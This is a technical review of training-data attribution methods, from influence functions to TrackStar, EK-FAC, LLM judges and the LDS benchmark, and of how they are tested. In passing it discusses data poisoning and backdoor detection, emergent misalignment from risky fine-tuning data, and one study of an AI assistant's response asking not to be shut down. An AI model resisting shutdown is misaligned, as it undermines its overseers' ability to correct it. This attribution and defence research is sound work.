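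A more serious limit is that the theorem compares two derivatives, neither of which has to match the effect of removing an example. Suppose half of all runs end at a minimum where the output is 0 and half at one where it is 10. Removing an example moves neither minimum but raises the share of runs that end at the second to 60%. The average output rises by 1, but the influence function is 0 at both minima because it only measures how far each minimum moves.

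Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second argument, which replaces training with sampling from a Boltzmann distribution. The probability of each setting of the weights falls exponentially with its loss, and a noisy version of gradient descent samples from this distribution in the long run. They prove that when the distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, shifting each sample by its influence function is the best small shift for matching the distribution after a training example is slightly reweighted. However, they assume that the example's loss is the same at all the global minima, so reweighting it cannot favour one minimum over another.

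### Covariances in place of an inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also average over a distribution of models, but they centre theirs on one trained model. Their local posterior is

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

It favours weights that fit the data and lie close to $\hat\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets how close. The Bayesian influence of $z_k$ is the rate at which the average behaviour under this distribution changes as $z_k$ gets more weight. Adding $\epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta)$ to the total loss multiplies each probability by $e^{-\epsilon\ell(z_k;\theta)}$ before normalisation. Differentiating the average at $\epsilon=0$ then gives

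$$-\mathbb{E}[B\,\ell_k]+\mathbb{E}[B]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_k]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z_k;\theta),\,B(q;\theta)\big).$$

The formula contains no Hessian. If changes to the weights that raise the loss on a training document also tend to raise the loss on the query, the covariance is positive and the document is helpful.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, with $\gamma=0$, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance $\frac18$. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and $\theta$ is −1.5, so the predicted change in the mean from removing the 10 is −1.5, the same as with the influence function. For the squared loss on a test value of 5, the prediction is +3.03, compared with +3 from the influence function and a true effect of +8. The extra 0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses within the posterior. The prediction is still far from the true effect because the method extrapolates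 linearly in the example's weight. Setting $\gamma=8$ halves the predicted change in the mean, as damping would. Kreer and colleagues prove more generally that the leading term of their score is the classical influence function when the Hessian is invertible.

In practice, they start at the trained weights and take noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards those weights. They record the losses on the training and query examples as they go, and compute the covariances from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which adopts the method, calls this estimate unbiased. The estimate is unbiased only if the samples come from the local posterior, and Kreer and colleagues warn that the usual guarantees for this kind of sampling may fail in neural networks.

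Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian scores by retraining a ResNet-9 on random subsets of CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiment five times. Measured by LDS, the scores matched influence functions computed with EK-FAC, with a slight advantage on smaller datasets, and beat TRAK. But they took about five times as long. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attributed to sampling being harder. On the largest Pythia models they tried, their method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. They could not feasibly retrain models that large, so the accuracy of the scores at that scale is unknown.

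Kreer and colleagues describe their score as a version of distributional attribution that measures a shift in the mean. However, their distribution is over weights near one model. Its spread depends on $\gamma$ and a temperature setting, and they say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose either. That spread need not resemble the spread between training runs, so the local score is closer to the PBRF, which also measures how a finished model would respond to reweighting.

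### Information lost when examples are missing

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a set of examples $S$ by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it:

$$\mathcal{H}[f_*\mid\mathcal{D}\setminus S]-\mathcal{H}[f_*\mid\mathcal{D}],$$

where $f_*$ is the model's output on the query and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A trained network gives one definite output, so the paper substitutes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. It treats two inputs as related if the network's outputs on them have similar gradients. The score is then half the logarithm of the variance without $S$ divided by the variance with it.

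This variance does not depend on the labels. If one estimates a single quantity from four equally noisy measurements, with almost no prior information, removing any one of them raises the variance by a third. The score is therefore $\frac12\ln\frac43$, or 0.14, whether the missing measurement is the 2 or the 10, even though removing the 2 changes the estimate by +0.67 and removing the 10 changes it by −2. The score is also never negative, since removing data from this kind of model cannot make it more certain, so it can't represent the split case, where removing the example makes the output more predictable.

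Finding the best set under this score is hard, so the paper also uses information gain, the certainty that $S$ would provide if it were the only training data. The two scores agree to leading order when the assumed measurement noise is very large. Information gain has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection holds. But the guarantee applies to certainty in the Gaussian process and doesn't bound the effect of retraining the network.

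One test removed the highest-scoring images of the query's own class and retrained the model. Removing the images ranked highest by the information scores caused more misclassifications than the other methods did on FashionMNIST, and slightly more than TRAK did on CIFAR-10. For a BERT model, influence functions did better when few examples were removed. In a backdoor test, 1% of the training images carried a small pattern and a wrong label. The main score put all 50 relevant images in its top 50, whereas influence functions found about 6% of them. Simple feature similarity found 98.5%, so a method can do well on this test without a good estimate of what training would do. Information gain was better for building small training sets. A network trained on 500 images selected by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, against 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images selected by influence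 functions.

None of these tests compared the predicted uncertainty with the disagreement among retrained models. The paper also tuned the noise level, which is part of the score's definition, on held-out data.

### One deployed model or a training recipe

An auditor who wants to know why a deployed model gave a harmful answer needs a training example's effect on the run that produced that model. In the split case, if the deployed model's output is +1, the example changed that output even though its average effect is 0. Computing the effect on one run requires the original batch order and a training process smooth enough for the prediction to hold. Without the batch order, an auditor can only measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, using the local posterior or the PBRF.

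A developer choosing data for the next model doesn't know how the random choices in training will turn out. In the swap case, removing the example would have reversed the last model's output, but it doesn't change the next model's chances of producing either output. The average effect is a better guide, unless the developer is worried about rare failures. Suppose removing one group of documents lowers a harm score by 1 point in every run, while removing another lowers it by 100 points in one run out of 100. The average effects are equal, but only the second removal prevents a severe failure, so the developer needs to compare the distributions of scores.

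Copyright claims don't fit neatly into either category, because they concern one model whose run nobody may be able to repeat. Suppose someone trains models on data that includes the claimant's work, then trains others without it using different seeds, and estimates that out of every 100 seeds, 90 would produce a disputed output with the work and 30 would without it. Of the 90 seeds that produce the output with the work, at least 60 need the work to do so, because only 30 seeds produce the output without it. At most 70 need it, because only 70 seeds fail to produce the output without it. The probability that the deployed model needed the work is therefore between 67% and 78%. Training on each new seed twice, with and without the work, can narrow that range by showing how many of the seeds that produce the output with the work fail to produce it without. But only repeating the original run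 without the work could settle the question for the deployed model.

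## Why heuristic methods dominate in practice

Researchers can retrain a small network with and without a document, but a large language model is expensive to train even once. Most attribution for large models therefore uses heuristic methods, which have no known bound on how far their scores can be from a stated estimand. Even the influence function, which needs no retraining, involves objects far too large to store. The table lists their sizes for a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number.

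| Object | Numbers in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | $4.9\times10^{19}$ | 98 exabytes |
| Gradient of one example | $7\times10^{9}$ | 14 gigabytes |
| Gradients of a billion examples | $7\times10^{18}$ | 14 exabytes |
| The same gradients, compressed to 4,096 numbers each | $4.1\times10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |

LiSSA doesn't store the Hessian, but it may need thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Computing the gradients of all the training examples also takes roughly as much work as one pass of training through the data, and anyone who can't store them has to repeat that work for new queries.

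Compression solves the storage problem, since 8 terabytes fits on a few ordinary hard drives, but it reduces accuracy. Each common shortcut also discards something else from the formula $\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell$.

### Gradient similarity

The simplest shortcut ignores curvature and scores each example by

$$\nabla\ell(q;\hat\theta)^\top\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

This score still has an estimand, which is how much one small gradient step on $z_k$ would lower the query's loss. But with the identity matrix in place of $H^{-1}$, it no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. In the damping example, the exact inverse made example B four times as influential as example A, but the gradient product makes A 25 times as influential as B.

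### Random projection and TRAK

Random projection compresses gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix $P$, which has one row for each number kept. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this roughly preserves inner products. With 4,096 rows and gradients scaled to length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Few other steps in these methods have a known error. The projection error can still matter in a large search, because the largest of a billion such errors would be about six times the typical one, which would make some unrelated document seem to have a similarity of 0.09 to the query.

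The lemma covers plain inner products, but many methods also need an inverse Hessian, which they compute after projecting. The score then describes a model whose weights can move only in the directions that $P$ keeps. Suppose $P$ keeps only the direction in which both parameters rise equally in the damping example. The curvature along it is 5.05, the average of the two parameters' curvatures (10 and 0.1), so A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.04, compared with exact scores of 0.5 and 2. Real projections keep thousands of directions, but these are a far smaller share of the total than the half kept in this example.

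TRAK combines projection with a formula from logistic regression, where good estimates of leave-one-out effects already exist.

1. Take the behaviour to be the log-odds of the right answer, $f(z;\theta)$, and replace it with its tangent at the trained weights. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)$.
2. Project these gradients to get $\phi(z)=P\,\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)$, and stack the training examples' projected gradients as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$.
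3. Estimate each example's contribution with one step of Newton's method. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer on $z_k$, and $W$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\phi(q)^\top K\,\phi(z_k)\,(1-p_k)}{1-p_k(1-p_k)\,\phi(z_k)^\top K\,\phi(z_k)},\qquad K=(\Phi^\top W\Phi)^{-1}.$$

4. Drop the denominator and $W$, which leaves $\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_k)\,(1-p_k)$.
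5. Average the results over a handful of trained models.

A positive score means that $z_k$ raises the query's log-odds. The denominator in step 3 corrects for the example's own curvature, which the influence function left out when it predicted −1.5 instead of −2 for the mean of four numbers. TRAK drops this correction in step 4, but it already lost the link to retraining in step 1, because a network retrained without $z_k$ could learn different features and so have different gradients, while the logistic regression keeps the old ones. *Data Attribution*, a set of reading-group slides by Cherian, counts this substitution among four layers of approximation in TRAK. The slides also compare TRAK with other ways of making influence functions practical and find "no really clear picture of what is best".

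### TrackStar and normalised scores

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to search the whole pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which contained 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, represents each passage or query by the vector

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

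and scores a passage by the cosine similarity of its vector to the query's,

$$\frac{G(q)^\top G(z_k)}{\|G(q)\|\,\|G(z_k)\|}.$$

Here $V$ is the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt V$ amounts to using a diagonal curvature matrix. The projection $P$ then reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and $R$, the autocorrelation matrix of the projected gradients, is used in place of the rest of the curvature. The finished index took up 87 terabytes.

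The matrix $R$ is where TrackStar loses its link to a stated estimand. Chang and colleagues compute it as

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

where $R_{\text{train}}$ comes from training passages and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the test queries. For the full corpus they set $\lambda$ to 0.99, compared with 0.90 when they searched single Wikipedia sentences, because the corpus's longer passages tend to have larger gradients. The mixture plays down whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template, so the search returns fewer passages that merely resemble the template. But a passage's score for one query now depends on which other queries are in the test set. Adding unrelated questions would change the score, although the model and its training would be the same.

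Cosine similarity also measures a different quantity, because it divides by the length of the passage's vector. Suppose there is no curvature correction, the query's gradient is $(1,0)$, and passages X and Y have gradients $(3,4)$ and $(0.5,0)$. Their inner products with the query are 3 and 0.5, so a step on X would change the query's loss six times as much as a step on Y. But their cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1, which ranks Y first. If Y's gradient were a thousand times smaller, its cosine similarity would still be 1, even though a step on Y would barely change the query's loss.

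Normalised scores measure how strongly a passage affects the query relative to its effect on the loss overall, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But they don't estimate how much the model would change without the passage, and their sum doesn't predict the effect of removing a group of passages.

Researchers normalise gradients because long passages with large gradients otherwise dominate the results for many queries, regardless of subject. In TrackStar's tests, normalising even helped find passages that made the right answer more probable after the model trained on them for one more step. Chang and colleagues found this surprising, since the unnormalised product should better predict the effect of such a step. They attribute the result to lower noise. Normalising can therefore improve the ranking while making the size of the scores meaningless.

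### Kronecker factors and LoGra

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) kept more of the curvature and applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its stated estimand is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which requires the inverse of the damped Gauss–Newton matrix $G+\lambda I$.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses the structure of a neural network layer. Suppose the layer's input $a$ has $M$ entries and the gradient with respect to its output, $s$, has $P$ entries. The gradient for the layer's weights is then the product $s\,a^\top$. K-FAC makes two assumptions about these gradients.

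- Gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, so $G$ breaks up into one block for each layer.
- Within a layer, $a$ and $s$ are independent, so the layer's block is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]=A\otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. If $M$ and $P$ are both 4,096, the exact block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 34 million between them. $A$ and $S$ need inverting only once, however many queries there are.

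The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $s$ are both 2 for half of the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$, which are both 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the principal directions of $A\otimes S$ but measures the average squared gradient along each one. This gives the correct 8 in the single-weight case. With more weights, it still ignores correlations between directions and between layers.

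The derivation doesn't bound the error from these assumptions, so we know what EK-FAC is meant to estimate but not how close it gets. Grosse and colleagues tested how well their scores matched the PBRF, but say they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. To save compute, they also included only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which are one part of each transformer block, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They chose some candidate passages using TF-IDF, a word-matching score, and a passage that such a filter rejects never gets an influence score. Some of the responses they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed influence on the pretrained model.

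LoGra, introduced by Choe and colleagues in 2024, uses the same product structure for compression. Instead of computing the full gradient $s\,a^\top$ and then projecting it, one projects the two vectors separately and multiplies the results:

$$(P_{\text{out}}\,s)(P_{\text{in}}\,a)^\top.$$

If each projection keeps 64 numbers, a layer's gradient shrinks to $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas an ordinary random projection to the same size would need 69 billion. TrackStar uses an equivalent projection. LoGra also measures curvature with the autocorrelation of the compressed gradients and normalises its scores. The projection makes LoGra a looser approximation to the influence function because it limits how the weights can move, and the normalised scores no longer approximate that function.

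Researchers often combine these shortcuts. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) applies K-FAC to compressed gradients and normalises the scores. Results reported as "K-FAC" in two papers can therefore measure different quantities.

### Text search, embeddings and judges

Other methods measure how similar two texts are rather than approximating influence. BM25, a standard text-search formula, gives a passage a high score if it contains many of the query's words, especially rare ones. Embedding similarity compares vectors that a separate model produces for the query and the passage. Neither method uses the model under study, so the ranking would be the same for a model that was never trained on the corpus. Both are useful for finding a source that supports an answer, and BM25 did this better than TrackStar in Chang and colleagues' tests. But an output can closely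 resemble training data that had little effect on it, as Dai and Gifford found with generated images.

A more flexible option is to have a language model judge each training document. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate documents from −5 to 5 for how much they might encourage a given behaviour. They first tested this on a mix of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless ones. The 6,000 documents that the judge rated highest included 97.3% of the risky ones, and the model retrained without them gave no misaligned answers. Removing the same number by EK-FAC score left 12.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 13.9% after random removal.

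The judge did much worse on broad habits that a model picked up in fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of documents that any one method ranked highest for validating feelings did not reduce that habit, even though fewer than 0.2% of the fine-tuning documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". For most of the behaviours, no method beat random removal. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

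*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) also says that judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Its example is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's responses and can inherit its unwanted traits. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reproduces this with teachers such as Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion. The trait can pass to the student even after filtering removes every document that obviously displays it, which leaves little for a judge to find.

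Suppose 25,000 documents each raise a trait by the same tiny amount. Removing any 10% of them would undo about 10% of the increase, so removing the highest-scoring documents would do no better than removing random ones, even if the scores were perfect. For the habits they studied, Rosser and Lee think it more likely that fine-tuning brings out an assistant persona the model already had, because training on coding problems alone also produced many of these habits. The documents would then be interchangeable, like copies of the same fact, and removing some of them might change nothing. In either case, there may have been no small group of responsible documents to find, so the failure to beat random removal doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate.

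### Unlearning in place of retraining

GUDA, published at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the effect of removing a group as its estimand and replaces only the retraining, using a short round of unlearning for each group of images. The score for a generated image $q$ is then

$$\text{ELBO}(q;\hat\theta)-\text{ELBO}(q;\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k}),$$

where $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k}$ are the weights after unlearning group $k$. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a computable lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives the image. A large score means that the image became much less probable after unlearning. As *GUDA* points out, one can prepare the unlearned models in advance and reuse them for any number of queries. This suits a dozen artistic styles better than a million individual authors, since every group needs its own model.

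Using an unlearned model in place of a retrained one is an approximation, because the two can differ. If other sites have reprinted a newspaper's articles, retraining without the newspaper may change almost nothing. But if unlearning makes the model forget the content of the articles, the newspaper gets a large score. *GUDA* reports that its method identified the most influential object categories and styles more reliably than visual similarity did. However, object categories and styles are fairly distinct groups, so these tests may provide little evidence about how the method performs on groups that overlap heavily.

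### Why shortcuts win

Retraining a large model for every document costs too much, but cost doesn't fully explain which shortcuts people choose instead. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, the judge was the most expensive attribution method overall, ahead of EK-FAC, because it had to read every document again for each behaviour. By mid-2024, influence functions with compressed gradients already looked affordable for companies that train frontier models, at about the cost of another pretraining run plus a great deal of storage. But nobody knew how accurate the scores would be at that scale.

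The number of queries matters more. For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the 5,415 factual questions in Chang and colleagues' tests would need the equivalent of at least 16,000 training runs. With a stored index, each new question needs one gradient and a search. Sindlinger and colleagues left out MAGIC and SOURCE because both scale poorly to many queries.

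Other methods require access to the training run or its records. Unrolling needs the saved states and batch order, and In-Run Data Shapley has to run during training. People investigating a finished model often have only the final weights and perhaps the data, so they can't use either method. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* could compare a model before and after one stage of training because the developers of OLMo 2 had released intermediate checkpoints.

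Evaluation also tends to reward plausible results. Fact-tracing tests usually count a retrieved passage as correct if it states the fact, whether or not it influenced the model, which favours text search. People reading a list of top results also tend to judge passages by how plausible they look. When Grosse and colleagues studied a response in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down, the top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model was from a science-fiction story about a ship's lonely computer. The match is striking, but it doesn't show that the response would have been different without the story. *TRAK* warns that such inspection is often subjective and unreliable.

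Weak methods probably stay in use mainly because researchers lack a reference to check them against. If they can't retrain the model, a bad score has no visible consequences. Easier tests can also hide failures. In a test with only 300 wrong candidates per query, TRAK scored 0.401, where 1 means that a correct passage always ranks first. When Chang and colleagues made it search 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They blame this largely on the choice of behaviour and the lack of normalisation, which the small test had not exposed. People need shortcuts because of cost and the number of queries, but without a reference they have little basis for choosing between those shortcuts.

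### When a cheap score is enough

People who use heuristic methods for filtering or debugging can reasonably argue that a score is useful to them even if it doesn't estimate influence accurately. They use it to make a short list of documents that might be causing a fault, then check the list by removing those documents and retraining. If the fault goes away, the score was good enough for their purpose.

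CodeTracer uses heuristics to trace insecure code back to poisoned training files. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), its developers assumed that investigators would have no gradients from training. The system instead summarises what is unsafe about the model's code, searches the training files for similar logic, and has GPT-4.1 judge the 500 closest matches. In tests with over a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned ones, and removing the files it identified cut the attack's success rate almost to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar.

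This defence works when the harmful examples are recognisable and few enough to remove, and when someone has the resources to check the result. The first condition fails for inherited traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly for safety-relevant behaviour, and discusses seven possible reasons. The defence also doesn't cover uses where the score itself is the result, such as deciding how much to pay each author.

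A noisy score can still be useful for large groups of documents. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found TrackStar's scores for single documents "too noisy" to show which parts of a corpus supported which abilities. He averaged the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format, and used unlearning as a partial check. Making the model forget high-scoring topics, such as literature for a test of social reasoning, hurt the related ability more than a random baseline did. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If normalisation favours short documents, a topic with many short documents will look influential no matter how many are averaged.

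## How influence scores are tested without an agreed target

Researchers have mainly tested influence scores in five ways, each based on a different idea of the right answer.

| Test | What counts as right | Definition it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | The change after retraining without one example | The leave-one-out effect |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | The order of models retrained on random subsets | Effects that add up, at one subset size |
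| Finding mislabelled data | The examples whose labels someone changed | An example's influence on its own loss |
| Retrieving facts | Passages that state the fact | The text that supports an answer caused it |
| Recovering planted data | The examples someone inserted | The planted group is the cause, and nothing else is |

Leave-one-out correlation follows the classical definition most closely, but in a neural network one example's effect is often smaller than the variation between training runs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine attribution methods with random scoring in *dattri*, a paper on their software library of the same name. On neural networks, all nine did about as badly as random on leave-one-out correlation, so the test could not be used to rank them.

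To test whether a method can find mislabelled data, the dattri benchmark flips some labels and ranks the examples by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. A method can do well here without predicting how any example affects the model's other outputs. Some methods are bound to fail. Gradient cosine similarity gives every example the same self-influence, because the cosine of a vector with itself is always 1. It did no better than random, whereas the plain gradient product did, even though the two methods had equal ratings on the LDS.

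Planted data can also mislead when the examples are redundant. If someone plants 500 examples that all teach a model the same misbehaviour, the examples can act like copies of one document, so that each has an exact leave-one-out effect close to zero. A method that returned these exact effects would fail the test.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier plant whole invented articles, so each fact has a known source. Their FakeWiki benchmark contains 3,537 of these encyclopedia-style articles, along with paraphrases and decoys on the same topics that make word matching less useful. But the task is to find the document that best supports a response, which need not be the one that influenced it most.

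### The linear datamodeling score

The LDS tests whether scores predict the effects of removing random groups. Chen and colleagues define it for a chosen removal fraction $p$. Let $s_i$ be a method's estimate of how much removing $z_i$ would change the behaviour on query $q$.

1. Draw $m$ random groups $R_1,\dots,R_m$, each containing $pn$ training examples.
2. Retrain without each group and record the actual change, $\Delta_j = B(q;\hat\theta_{-R_j})-B(q;\hat\theta)$.
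3. Predict each change by adding up the scores, $\hat\Delta_j=\sum_{z_i\in R_j}s_i$.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, then average it over the queries.

If there are no ties, and $d_j$ is the difference between the predicted and actual ranks of group $j$, the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, and let the behaviour be the squared loss on a test value of 5. The influence function estimates that removing them one at a time would change this loss by −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +3 respectively. Here are its predictions for removing four of the possible pairs.

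| Removed pair | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2.5 | +1.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | +1.5 | +5.25 | 4 | 4 |

The squared rank differences sum to 8, so the LDS is $1-48/60=0.2$. With all six pairs it would be 0.77, so the LDS depends heavily on which subsets are chosen when there are so few. If the order is random, the standard deviation of the rank correlation across $m$ retrained models is $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, or about 0.3 for the 12 models per seed that Lee and colleagues used to check attribution over a full training run.

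### What the LDS misses

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. If the behaviour in the example is the mean itself, every predicted change for these four pairs is half the actual one, yet the LDS is 1. It would still be 1 if the predictions were a million times too large. Since all the groups are the same size, adding any constant to every score also leaves the LDS unchanged, so scores that mark every example as helpful can have the same LDS as scores that mark every example as harmful.

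It also provides little information about a query that depends on one or two rare examples. With 1% of the data removed at random and 50 retrained models, about 60% of the examples are in every model's training set, so their scores don't enter the calculation. If a query depends on three identical copies, the chance that any of the 50 models is trained with all three removed is about one in 20,000.

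A high LDS at one removal fraction doesn't guarantee a high one at another. For the loss in the worked example, the influence function ranks the four single removals perfectly, but its LDS for pairs is lower. LDS can also depend on whether the retrained models reuse the original random seed, as they do in MAGIC's tests.

Even with an agreed estimand, the choice of metric can change which method scores best. Chen and colleagues wanted to approximate exact metagradients for many queries using only a few backward passes through training. Suppose one query's true influences are a hundred times as large as another's and unrelated to them, and there is only enough compute to get one query right. Choosing the query with the larger influences minimises the total squared error, but either choice is equally good for the average LDS, which gives every query equal weight. They therefore designed two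 algorithms, MAGE for squared error and SPELL for the LDS. On an image classifier and a small language model, each beat the existing alternatives on the objective it was designed for.

### Holding a property out of the corpus

With natural text, nobody knows in advance which sentences taught a model something. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore divided a corpus into sentences with some property, such as a point of grammar, and sentences without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and a second only on the sentences without the property. A query passed their check if the full model preferred the correct sentence to an incorrect counterpart and the second model did not. For these queries, they tested whether influence methods gave the highest scores to the sentences with the property.

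They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed and normalised gradients, and used BM25 text search as a baseline. Each method ranked about five million sentences by their score for the correct member of the pair minus their score for the incorrect one.

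The four grammatical properties were:

- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context
- questions that keep "which" next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- "there are" followed by a suitable quantifier ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars").

The next table gives the results for the largest models. The last three columns show what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

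| Property | Accuracy with all text | Accuracy without property | Queries that passed | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "There are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |

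K-FAC did best on all four. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched K-FAC on "which" questions and did worse on the other two. The influence methods' successes also involved a lot of word overlap. When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time.

Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were related to the construction without containing it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The test counts such a sentence as a miss, even though it may have influenced the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues found that deleting influential sentences of this kind lowered grammatical accuracy more than deleting random sentences did. The percentages above could therefore understate how well the methods find influential text.

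The check on what the model learned also has a weakness, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and shuffled the data separately. At 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy on reflexives from 58.1% to 61.7%. The 276 queries that only the full model got right passed the check, but there were 312 that only the filtered model got right, so many of the 276 probably reflect chance differences between the two runs. The methods found reflexive sentences more often at the smaller budgets than at the larger ones, but at 68 million tokens that success is poor evidence that they found what taught the model.

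### Facts are harder to isolate

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They kept only facts whose entities appeared together in at least ten sentences of the training corpus. This left 601 facts for the model trained on the openly licensed text and 3,221 for a separate model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

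To hold out a fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of its entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common. Removing these sentences changed much less than the grammar filters had.

| Corpus | Right with all the text | Still right after filtering | Right only after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 113 | 61 | 30 |
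| Wikipedia | 659 | 398 | 158 |

Models trained without the sentences most likely to state these facts still got right more than half of those that the full models did. The filter may have missed some sentences because they used an unusual name, but a model can also answer correctly without having learned the fact. For example, it may choose "Paris" because that name appears far more often in its training data than the other candidate cities.

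For the facts that passed the check, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities with the openly licensed text, and at most 26% with Wikipedia. TrackStar was the best influence method and did better than BM25. Its lead over BM25 depends partly on subtracting the score for the incorrect statement. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction makes BM25 favor any sentence that mentions France. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

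Of the Wikipedia sentences ranked highest with K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities, and about 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to normalisation in the scoring, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

### Whether influential text has to state the fact

Tests on larger language models give similar results. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues, applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the relevant fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

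These results could mean that the methods fail to find influential text, or that influential text often doesn't state the fact. The filtering experiment supports the second explanation for many facts, since the models could answer without the sentences that a retrieval test would count as correct. If a thousand documents state the fact, an accurate leave-one-out score could also rank them all low, because the others remain when one is removed.

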